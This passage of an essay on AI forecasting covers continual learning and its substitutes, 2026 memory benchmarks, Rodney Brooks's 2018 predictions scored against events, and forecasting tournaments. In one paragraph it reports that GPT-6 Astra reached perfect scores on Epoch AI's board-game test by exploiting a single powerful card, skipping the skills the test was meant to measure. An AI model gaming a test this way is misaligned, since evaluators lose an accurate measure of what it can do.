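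Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to the essay that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded these as differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He also thought that other limitations kept AI from doing most useful tasks at the time. In software, models failed to match people who had just three hours, which is too little time for learning on the job to matter much. If he was right, solving continual learning in 2025 would have helped less than Patel expected.

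According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever also considered the lack of continual learning a major obstacle, while Amodei was more optimistic.

### Three proposed substitutes

The simplest substitute is to keep everything in the model's context. A language model can learn from examples in its context without changing its weights, and GPT-6 Astra did this quickly in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But if an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day, six months of work comes to about 8 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Leading models accept about a million, so the record would have to shrink to about an eighth of its length, before counting anything else the employee saw.

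*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job, even if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights as it works. Such updates often cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities. Dwarkesh Patel objects that summaries lose the reasons behind decisions. When he used the coding tool Claude Code, it would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because its summary of the session had left out why they made it.

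The remaining substitute is to retrain the model often. A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested considering a large group of AI agents rather than a single one. The agents could notice which skills they lacked, build practice environments and train their successors. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill and AI needs 1,000 times as much experience. Ten thousand copies working around the clock would collect those million hours in 100 hours, or about four days. Bouchard estimates that people learn StarCraft more than 2,500 times faster than AI does, and even at that ratio the copies would need less than two weeks.

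Frequent retraining only works if there is enough experience to collect. The same reader conceded that AI could not learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. Patel's video editor has a similar problem on a small scale. Ten thousand copies could learn video editing in general, but only Patel can teach them what he wants, and he can comment on only so many clips. Frequent retraining is therefore a better substitute for learning a profession than for learning one employer's habits.

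Continual learning might also be solved directly rather than bypassed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought lasting weight updates closer than most people assume. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the founders of the start-up Engram describe models that are "always training" on new material. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in another Sequoia interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The interviewees are building companies around the idea, so their optimism is not strong evidence.

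Even if weight updates work, they may cost too much for some users. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* explains that providers run models efficiently by processing thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Running a separate set of weights for one customer could be more than 100 times less efficient. Large companies could avoid most of that inefficiency, but a small business might keep using notes because they are cheap.

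### What tests found in 2026

The coding and office assistants Codex and Claude Cowork already rely on written memory. They can save notes and reusable instructions and consult them later. Several groups have tested how much this kind of memory helps.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related problems in six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, and should need fewer searches as it learns what the names mean. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

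The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, compared with 18.2% for the same model with a notepad. With GPT-5.4, the full history and a memory system called Mem0 both achieved about 20%, while another memory system, ACE, achieved 9% at more than three times the cost. Systems often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback. These results count against the elaborate memory systems of mid-2026 more than against the idea of a substitute, because keeping the history in context helped. But the sequences had only tens of problems, much less than six months of work, and the researchers did not test weight updates.

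*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used longer assignments from 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, using what it learned earlier. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. These scores do not separate poor learning from the ordinary difficulty of the work, because an agent that passed 75% of the levels it reached, without improving or declining along the way, would get almost the same results (about 46% of levels and 24% of tasks). A second attempt, with feedback on what went wrong, added a median of only 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested.

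Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a cleaner comparison, in which five AI agents worked through series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent did each series twice, once keeping its files and conversation from earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher when they had kept their earlier work. At the deadline the average difference was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents scored higher with their earlier work than without it.

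Part of the early lead comes from the scoring, since an agent scored zero until it submitted something that worked, and the experienced agents did so up to nine minutes sooner. Saving nine minutes out of 30 is still useful, but experience mostly made the agents faster, while an employee with years of experience usually does better work too. The researchers repeated the comparison for only one of the five agents, so the small differences at the deadline may be noise.

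The fastest change came in a board game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model plays an obscure wilderness game ten times, takes notes, and is graded on the better of its last two scores. There are 21 objectives. Epoch AI's launch report in July was titled *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after eight practice games than with no practice, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI found that more capable models also took better notes. It had not given them a new way to learn, so general progress apparently made note-taking, an old substitute for learning, work better.

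Longer contexts did not always help in this game. Epoch AI compared summarizing the conversation after 250,000 tokens with summarizing it only when the context was almost full. GPT-5.5 did 13.3 percentage points better with the earlier summaries, while Claude Fable 5 did 11.9 points worse. A forecaster who assumes that a bigger context window will replace learning also has to consider whether the model can use what is in it.

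GPT-6 Astra then found a bypass within the test. Epoch AI reports that it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid managing fatigue and planning efficient journeys, both skills the game was supposed to test. The best human player had also used the card. Epoch AI banned it to measure learning more broadly, which was sensible for that purpose, but an employer who only wanted to win the game would have allowed it.

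### What would count as a bypass

These tests lasted hours or days, while Patel's claim is about months. He proposed a suitable standard, which is whether an AI video editor understands his preferences and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. The table applies the same standard to any job.

| Result after six months | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Notes, long contexts or routine retraining make the AI as useful as a good human hire | Bypass |
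| The AI is so capable from the start that it matches the hire while learning very little | Bypass |
| Lasting updates from its own experience make it as useful as the hire | Continual learning solved |
| It improves for a few weeks, then stays well below the hire | The substitutes have failed so far |

People need months of practice at a job partly because they start with so little knowledge. An AI that starts with more might do some jobs well without ever improving at them. It would fail a test of continual learning even though it could do work that was thought to require continual learning.

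Success at one job would not be enough, for the same reason that success at chess was not. Software would be a particularly poor choice, because programmers write down most of what matters and a computer can check the result. A better set of jobs would include some that depend on one person's taste, some whose results take months to appear, and some where old lessons stop being true. If AI reached the human standard in all of these with fixed weights, it would be hard to still call continual learning a bottleneck for non-physical work.

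A single bad product would not show that the substitutes can't work, either. Stronger evidence would be if models kept improving at everything else while the gap between AI and an experienced employee stayed the same size. The board game results suggest that substitutes can work, but Patel had not changed his mind in August 2026, when he wrote that models still could not do whole jobs by passing notes from session to session.

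Until someone runs a test of this length, a forecaster can at least state separate probabilities for solving the problem and for bypassing it. Suppose a forecaster gives lasting, humanlike learning a 30% chance of arriving by 2032, and gives the substitutes a 40% chance of being good enough if it hasn't. The chance of getting past this obstacle is then 58%. If the forecaster gives the substitutes no chance, it is 30%.

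## A 2018 list checked against events

Bouchard's list is too recent to check against events, but Rodney Brooks published a similar one in July 2018. Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, thought people were badly underestimating how far off human-level AI was.

### Seven hard things

Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* described seven things that AI could hardly do. He had two imaginary systems in mind: a robot that looks after an old person at home and a program that plans services such as a dialysis ward.

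| Ability | Why Brooks thought it was distant |
|---|---|
| Real perception | A few pieces of tape made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign |
| Real manipulation | A robot hand on sale in 2017 had the same basic design as one he programmed in the 1970s |
| Reading a book | Writers leave out the background knowledge that human readers share |
| Diagnosing and repairing things | He knew of no robot that would notice if the roof blew off the house it was in |
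| Relating behavior to maps | Programs could not work out for themselves how people would move around a planned building |
| Writing or debugging a program | No AI could understand even a short piece of ordinary code |
| Bonding with humans | Researchers had worked on it for only about 25 years, and it was the most speculative item |

Brooks chose the seven as examples and said many other things were just as hard. He gave almost no dates, but he did compare how close the problems seemed to being solved. Maps seemed closest, while programming was "not even in the same galaxy." That ranking can still be checked against events.

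### Programming

Brooks tried two small experiments to show how much understanding a programmer needs. He wrote a routine that reverses a list, replaced its meaningful names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One ran it, crashed it repeatedly, and guessed that it stepped through a list. The other worked out on paper that it reversed the list. Brooks then read a short procedure from Apple's TextEdit program and inferred much about the rest of the software from it. He guaranteed that no AI of the time could do the same. He reasoned that if one could understand his list routine, every programmer would already be using it.

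Eight years later, AI writes most of the code at some leading companies. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. Amodei's 90% forecast, which Bouchard counted as a failure, came true at his own company about a year late.

AI writes most of the production code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but people still do part of the job. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The volume of code can also overstate progress. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

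Even so, Brooks was wrong about this by a wide margin. He had doubted that AI could read and debug real programs at all, and it now does so every day. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) acknowledges "real progress" in coding assistants but calls programming a narrow field. In 2018 he had put programming further away than any other item on his list.

### Perception and reading

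Brooks thought human perception relied on perhaps a hundred evolved tricks. One is color constancy, which lets people see a stop sign as red even in light so odd that a camera records a different color. People can also recognize a face from a tiny picture, or tell over the phone that a caller is driving.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested simple abilities of this kind with 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants, their average dropped to 86%. The stricter score is more relevant to Brooks's example, because a stop sign with tape on it is a close variant of an ordinary stop sign.

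Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The 73% depends partly on how many questions involve images, so it doesn't show how often models misread an ordinary scene. But Brooks's concern about perception has held up better than his concern about programming. Models see far better than in 2018 but still make visual mistakes a child wouldn't.

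He argued that books leave out most of what a reader needs to know. They don't explain, for example, that a polyester shirt can't be used as a salad ingredient. Mathematical proofs also have gaps that readers fill in.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, but Brooks had warned against this kind of evidence. He argued that a person who passes an exam usually understands the subject, while a program that passes may be able to do little else. In 1961, a program by Jim Slagle outperformed MIT students at calculus, but it did not go on to master the rest of the curriculum. Brooks's objection is a good one for exam scores but weaker for the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, because nobody had the answers and some of the solutions combined methods from earlier papers.

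Brooks's one dated claim about reading was that more than fifty years would pass before an AI could meet the requirements for an MIT degree. He was "supremely confident" of this, and the required swimming test was not his only reason. The period runs to 2068, so it is too early to call him right, and laboratory courses may keep AI from meeting the requirements for a while. But his confidence already looks misplaced for the written work.

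### Hands and repairs

The physical abilities have improved much more slowly. In 2018, warehouse robots could bring shelves of goods to one place, but people still had to pick and pack each item. Robots had made very little progress with floppy objects such as cloth and meat.

Brooks reported that by January 2026 suction grippers had become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles, in warehouses as well as laboratories. A suction cup bends to fit the object, so the robot needs less skill. This gets around part of the warehouse problem, but it doesn't help a robot button a shirt. Hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly, and machine learning had not sped this up.

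A 2018 companion essay, Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, uses a six-year-old's abilities as the standard for dexterity. Six-year-olds can tie their shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, fold clothes and safely pick up a cat. No robot at the time could do any of this in an unfamiliar place with unfamiliar objects.

Makers of humanoid robots say their machines will soon learn humanlike dexterity. In January 2026, Brooks replied that none of these companies had shown a robot hand grasping things it couldn't see, or holding several small objects while manipulating them, as people do all the time. In their videos, the robots usually grasped things with a slow pinch, and in live demonstrations people controlled the robots remotely. He thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data, because they train robots mostly on what a task looks like and neglect the forces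 involved.

Brooks knows the subject well, but he isn't neutral, since his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. Humanoid companies have the opposite interest, yet some of their leaders agreed with much of what he said. In a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that Brooks quotes, the head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that did useful work. Their comments fit the very slow progress on grasping that Hanson heard about in 2014.

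Diagnosis and repair combine thinking with physical work. Brooks imagined a robot receiving a delivery of IKEA furniture. It would have to get the boxes up the steps, open them without damaging anything, find and understand the instructions, fetch the right tools and put the pieces together. A language model can now explain the instructions, or suggest why a toilet won't flush if someone describes the problem. Robots still can't reliably do the physical work, so this item is about half solved.

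### Maps and bonding

Two of the seven are hard to score. Some home robots navigate well, including Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner, although neither can manage steps. But Brooks also wanted a program that could simulate, with no human input, how patients and staff would move around a ward that hadn't been built yet. A language model could probably write such a simulation. Someone would have to build the ward to find out whether the simulation was accurate. It is unclear how far this ability has come, but there is no sign that it arrived before programming, as Brooks's ranking implied it would.

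For bonding, Brooks asked whether people and robots could have true empathy for each other. People's empathy for robots was never the difficult part. His student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robotic head that responded to tone of voice and followed people's movements, for her doctoral thesis in 2000. Kismet understood no English and spoke only nonsense, yet one volunteer took turns talking with it, showed it his watch and asked whether he was standing too close. If people's feelings are enough, robots had made a good start on bonding 18 years before Brooks listed it as hard. There is no agreed way to check whether a robot feels anything, so progress can't be judged if the empathy must be mutual.

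### The dated forecasts

Brooks published a separate set of forecasts about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, *My Dated Predictions* (2018), six months before the essay on hard things. Most of the forecasts give a no-earlier-than date, and a few also give a latest date. Brooks has scored them every January since. He doesn't score the essay, so the results leave out his misjudgment of programming.

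The table shows what he said about some of them in January 2026 and in a second review that summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in at least part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Seems to have happened eight years early, but people still help the cars |
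| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, declared 18 months early |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Nobody has shown one |
| Robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, declared 18 months early |
| Robot in use that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2028 | Right, declared 18 months early |
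| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| Conversational agent in use that has long-term context and doesn't repeat itself | 2025 | Too optimistic |

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the market leader in driverless taxis, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public in Denver*; Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

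Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to data from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In 2020 the company was aiming for 100 a week. But its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and the service is still small in many places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco but only dozens in Denver.

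Opinions about driverless cars have swung back and forth. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* said that skeptics had been proved right, because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. By the end of that year, Brooks was seeing up to four driverless Waymos on one block in San Francisco.

Brooks had said a general taxi service of this kind would not exist before 2032. In January 2025, he admitted that Waymo had one that "looks and feels like this" (Brooks, 2025), but he did not mark his forecast as wrong. Instead, he introduced a category, "hemming and hawing," for cases where something seems to have arrived early but is not what companies had promised. Companies had promised cars that would drive themselves, but Waymo's cars sometimes need guidance from remote staff.

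Waymo's cars still rely on remote staff, and problems arise when too many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco disabled thousands of traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The staff fell behind on these requests, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Remote staff also cost money, which weakens the economic case for removing the driver.

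Brooks raised this objection before Waymo succeeded. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) said that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely." For that reason, Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count the service that Waymo had opened to the public in a Phoenix suburb the previous October. But as he explained in 2025, Waymo's staff don't steer or brake; they only give advice, such as to change lanes and go around a parked truck. A car that drives itself with occasional advice seems to meet even his 2019 standard.

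A better defense is that Waymo doesn't pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they want. It has left Brooks half a block from his house in the rain. This is a shortcoming, but most passengers would call the service a driverless taxi, and the service arrived about eight years before the earliest date he had allowed.

The forecast about 50 cities has held up better, though Brooks declared victory before the outcome was settled. For this forecast, he relaxed his definition to count cars with remote helpers, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He assumed that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and would then need to grow fivefold in 2027. But it had 14 by September, up from five at the end of 2025. Adding cities at the same rate would bring it to about 32 by the end of 2027. If it kept growing by a factor of 2.8 every eight months, it would pass 50 well before then. The slower path seems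 more likely, since every city needs its own cars and support staff.

Industry forecasts from the same period were much too optimistic. Brooks keeps a list of promises that company executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reports that 17 of the 23 promises had come due and none had been kept. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 then on his list were due, and companies had not delivered any of them, even late. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

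Brooks judges the companies by his own strict standard, but few of the early promises would meet even a looser one. At the end of 2021, Waymo's public driverless service was still very small and operated in the Phoenix suburbs. Executives who predicted driverless city taxis by 2021 or earlier were at least three years too early, while Brooks was about eight years too late. The companies had promised cars that never need human help, and those cars don't exist yet, so the executives' error on that prediction is still growing.

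### Robots in homes

Brooks's forecasts about home robots have held up better. In January 2026 he knew of no robot that could navigate a cluttered home and handle even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which scramble about too wildly to be safe around children and can't do anything useful once they arrive. He says the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

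Care robots were further behind. By the summer, nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks he had named, such as helping someone out of bed or onto a toilet. Weight is a problem as well as skill. A walking robot strong enough to support an adult is heavy enough to badly hurt someone if it falls. Many companies are therefore building lighter robots, which can't hold a person up.

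Delivery robots have the same problem with real homes. In 2019, a carmaker and a robotics company released a film of a humanoid climbing out of a van and taking a package up three steps. Seven years later, Brooks thinks robots are not much closer to doing this. Food delivery robots are already on the streets, but for each delivery someone loads the food, the customer takes it out and a remote operator can take over.

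He now considers many of these forecasts too optimistic. He had expected governments to fund research on care robots as populations aged, but they did not. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036," which rules out the first several years of his original range for dexterous hands.

### How much the scores prove

A no-earlier-than forecast is easy to get right. Only an early arrival can prove it wrong, so a forecaster who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item on a list would have a perfect record until one of them happened. It also counts as equally correct whether the event happens a year after the date or never. Brooks has noticed this himself. He had predicted that freeways would not have special lanes for driverless cars before 2021, and then realized that nobody was trying to build them. In 2022 he asked,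 "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" and changed the verdict to "too optimistic."

These dates also come without probabilities. A forecaster who gives care robots a 40% chance of arriving before 2028 and one who gives them a 1% chance could both write "not before 2028," and both would be marked right if the robots didn't arrive. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, would score them differently. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

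| Stated chance of arrival before 2028 | Score if no robot arrives | Score if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

The confident forecaster does better if no robot arrives and much worse if one does. Brooks's record isn't enough to tell which of these forecasters he resembles, so nobody can measure his calibration.

He also grades his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3, an early large language model, among the year's "overhyped stupidities." A year later he wrote that the leading candidates for the next big thing, including the transformer design behind GPT-3, all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He said he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade on this prediction" if nothing else came along. In 2024 he decided that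 large language models were the next big thing and marked the forecast as correct, although these models are transformers, which are a form of deep learning.

One of the dates has also changed. The 2019 and 2021 scorecards give 2022 as the earliest year for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops, while the 2022 and 2026 scorecards give 2021. Brooks says he has never altered the original predictions. The change is probably a copying error, and his verdict would be the same with either date, but an independent scorer might have caught it.

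Brooks still deserves credit for publishing his forecasts, leaving them up and explaining how he scored each one, which gives readers what they need to dispute the results. Few forecasters on either side have done the same for eight years.

### Software, physical skill and deployment

Brooks was most wrong about software, where AI learned to program and to read far sooner than his descriptions suggested. He was closest to right about physical skill, as robots' hands have improved about as slowly as he expected, or more slowly. This pattern fits the shortage of robot training data that the roboticist on the LEAP panel described, since nobody has an archive of touch data for tasks such as pulling keys out of a pocket.

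Memory is an exception. Brooks expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he said he had been too optimistic. Chatbots had become more fluent than he expected, but he thought they still needed better memory and probably a way to keep updating the model. A forecaster who assumed that all software abilities would arrive early would have been wrong about memory.

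Deployment has been slow even where the technology works. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Almost forty years later, driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. He says that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread. AI programming spread much faster at Anthropic, where it went from a novelty to 90% of the code in under four years. But a company that makes a coding tool is bound to be among the first to adopt it, so its experience is weak evidence of how quickly a bank or a hospital will.

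Brooks's record on robot hands and robots in homes matters for forecasts of when robots will do most physical work. It matters much less for forecasts that use a definition like LEAP's, which covers only non-physical work and doesn't require anyone to have adopted the system.

The contrast between software and robots also rests on one forecaster, and it may partly reflect what he knows. Brooks has built robots for decades and has seen many demonstrations fail to become products. He has also written software for decades, including a compiler he maintained for 30 years, so he didn't misjudge AI programming because he was ignorant of programming. Perhaps knowing how hard the work was for people made him overestimate how hard it would be for machines. Comparable lists from other specialists in 2018, with dates and probabilities, would help to show whether physical skills are more predictable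 or Brooks was just a better judge of robots.

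## The record of surveys and tournaments

Brooks gave dates without probabilities, so his scorecard can't show whether he was too confident. Testing calibration requires forecasts with stated probabilities on a large set of questions, fixed in advance, that have clear answers.

The set of questions has to be large because chance can hide a forecaster's errors in a small one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance. About two should happen, but four could easily happen by chance, so four would not show whether the true rate was 10% or 20%. With 100 events, about ten should happen, and 20 would be strong evidence that the 10% forecasts were too low. The questions also have to be chosen before the outcomes are known, because people who choose them afterwards tend to pick the surprises.

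Hardly any decomposition forecast of AGI meets these conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stated their probabilities, but nine of the ten assume that earlier steps succeeded, so if researchers haven't invented the algorithms by 2043, nobody will find out whether 40% was a good estimate for AGIs learning faster than people. Bouchard gave AGI a chance of less than 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034. If it hasn't arrived by then, her forecast will score only slightly better than that of someone who said 10%, because she gave that outcome more than 99.98% and the other person gave it 90%. If it has arrived, the other person will have given that outcome more than 500 times the probability she did.

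The closest evidence comes from forecasts of single abilities, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. They test how well people judge the pace of progress, but not whether a list of subproblems contains the right items or how to combine them.

### A tournament from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

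| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Their four mistakes were related, because better language models raised all four scores. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the results were independent gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' probabilities give about 1 in 500. A forecaster who treats the requirements for AGI as independent similarly risks underestimating the chance that all of them will be met.

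The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much. A likely reason for the difference is that carbon capture needs expensive plants and paying customers, whereas a new AI model can take a test on the day it is finished.

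Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple extension of the current trend, or even the assumption that nothing would change. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend line. So a forecaster who studies the missing parts of AGI in detail can't assume that this makes the forecast more accurate than a trend line.

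Forecasters' accuracy over three years also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so it was little help in deciding whose forecasts about the distant future to trust.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a survey that asked researchers for longer-range forecasts, covering human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones. For seven of the narrower milestones, the table shows the date by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of being reached, alongside what has happened since.

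| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 but did not reliably beat the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Translate as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2024 | About 2023 |
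| Write a high school history essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a paper on which the best student had scored 90 |
| Choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals | About 2060 | AI proved such theorems in 2026, mostly ones that people had already posed |

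Some of these verdicts are judgment calls, because few of the milestones had a precise test. The seven are also among the easier ones to judge, so the proportion that came early is weak evidence of how well calibrated the researchers were.

The misses in mathematics are by far the largest, partly because its milestones were expected later, and a milestone expected in eight years can't arrive 25 years early. But the mistake would also have mattered most in mathematics. In 2016 a forecaster could reasonably have listed original mathematics as a requirement for AGI, taken the experts' date for it, and concluded that AGI was impossible before about 2060.

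Software milestones came early or roughly on time, while the laundry milestone came late. Brooks's list shows the same pattern, so his expertise in robots probably doesn't fully explain it, although a single household chore is weak evidence.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasts of test scores one year ahead have been much more accurate. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public, invited people to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI compared the 421 forecasters' median answers with the results.

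| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
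| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that, so the FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. The Cybench forecast missed by a wide margin because some forecasters thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking, and others called the test hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores.

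Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, $6.4 billion, the growth rates many forecasters used would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold in a year.

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading of their accuracy on test scores would put AI on track for that date. But forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well. People can agree about next year's scores but differ by decades on when AGI will arrive if they disagree about how much the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued for timelines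 of several decades.

The LEAP panel was less accurate over a short period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%.

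The jump was smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had still allowed five years for something that took weeks, but solving a couple more problems can change the score on such a small test considerably.

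### Task length

Several recent forecasts concern METR's measure of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures, which one can write like this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

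Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives a success rate of 50% when *t* equals *h*. *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *k* is 1, and about a tenth if *k* is 0.6.

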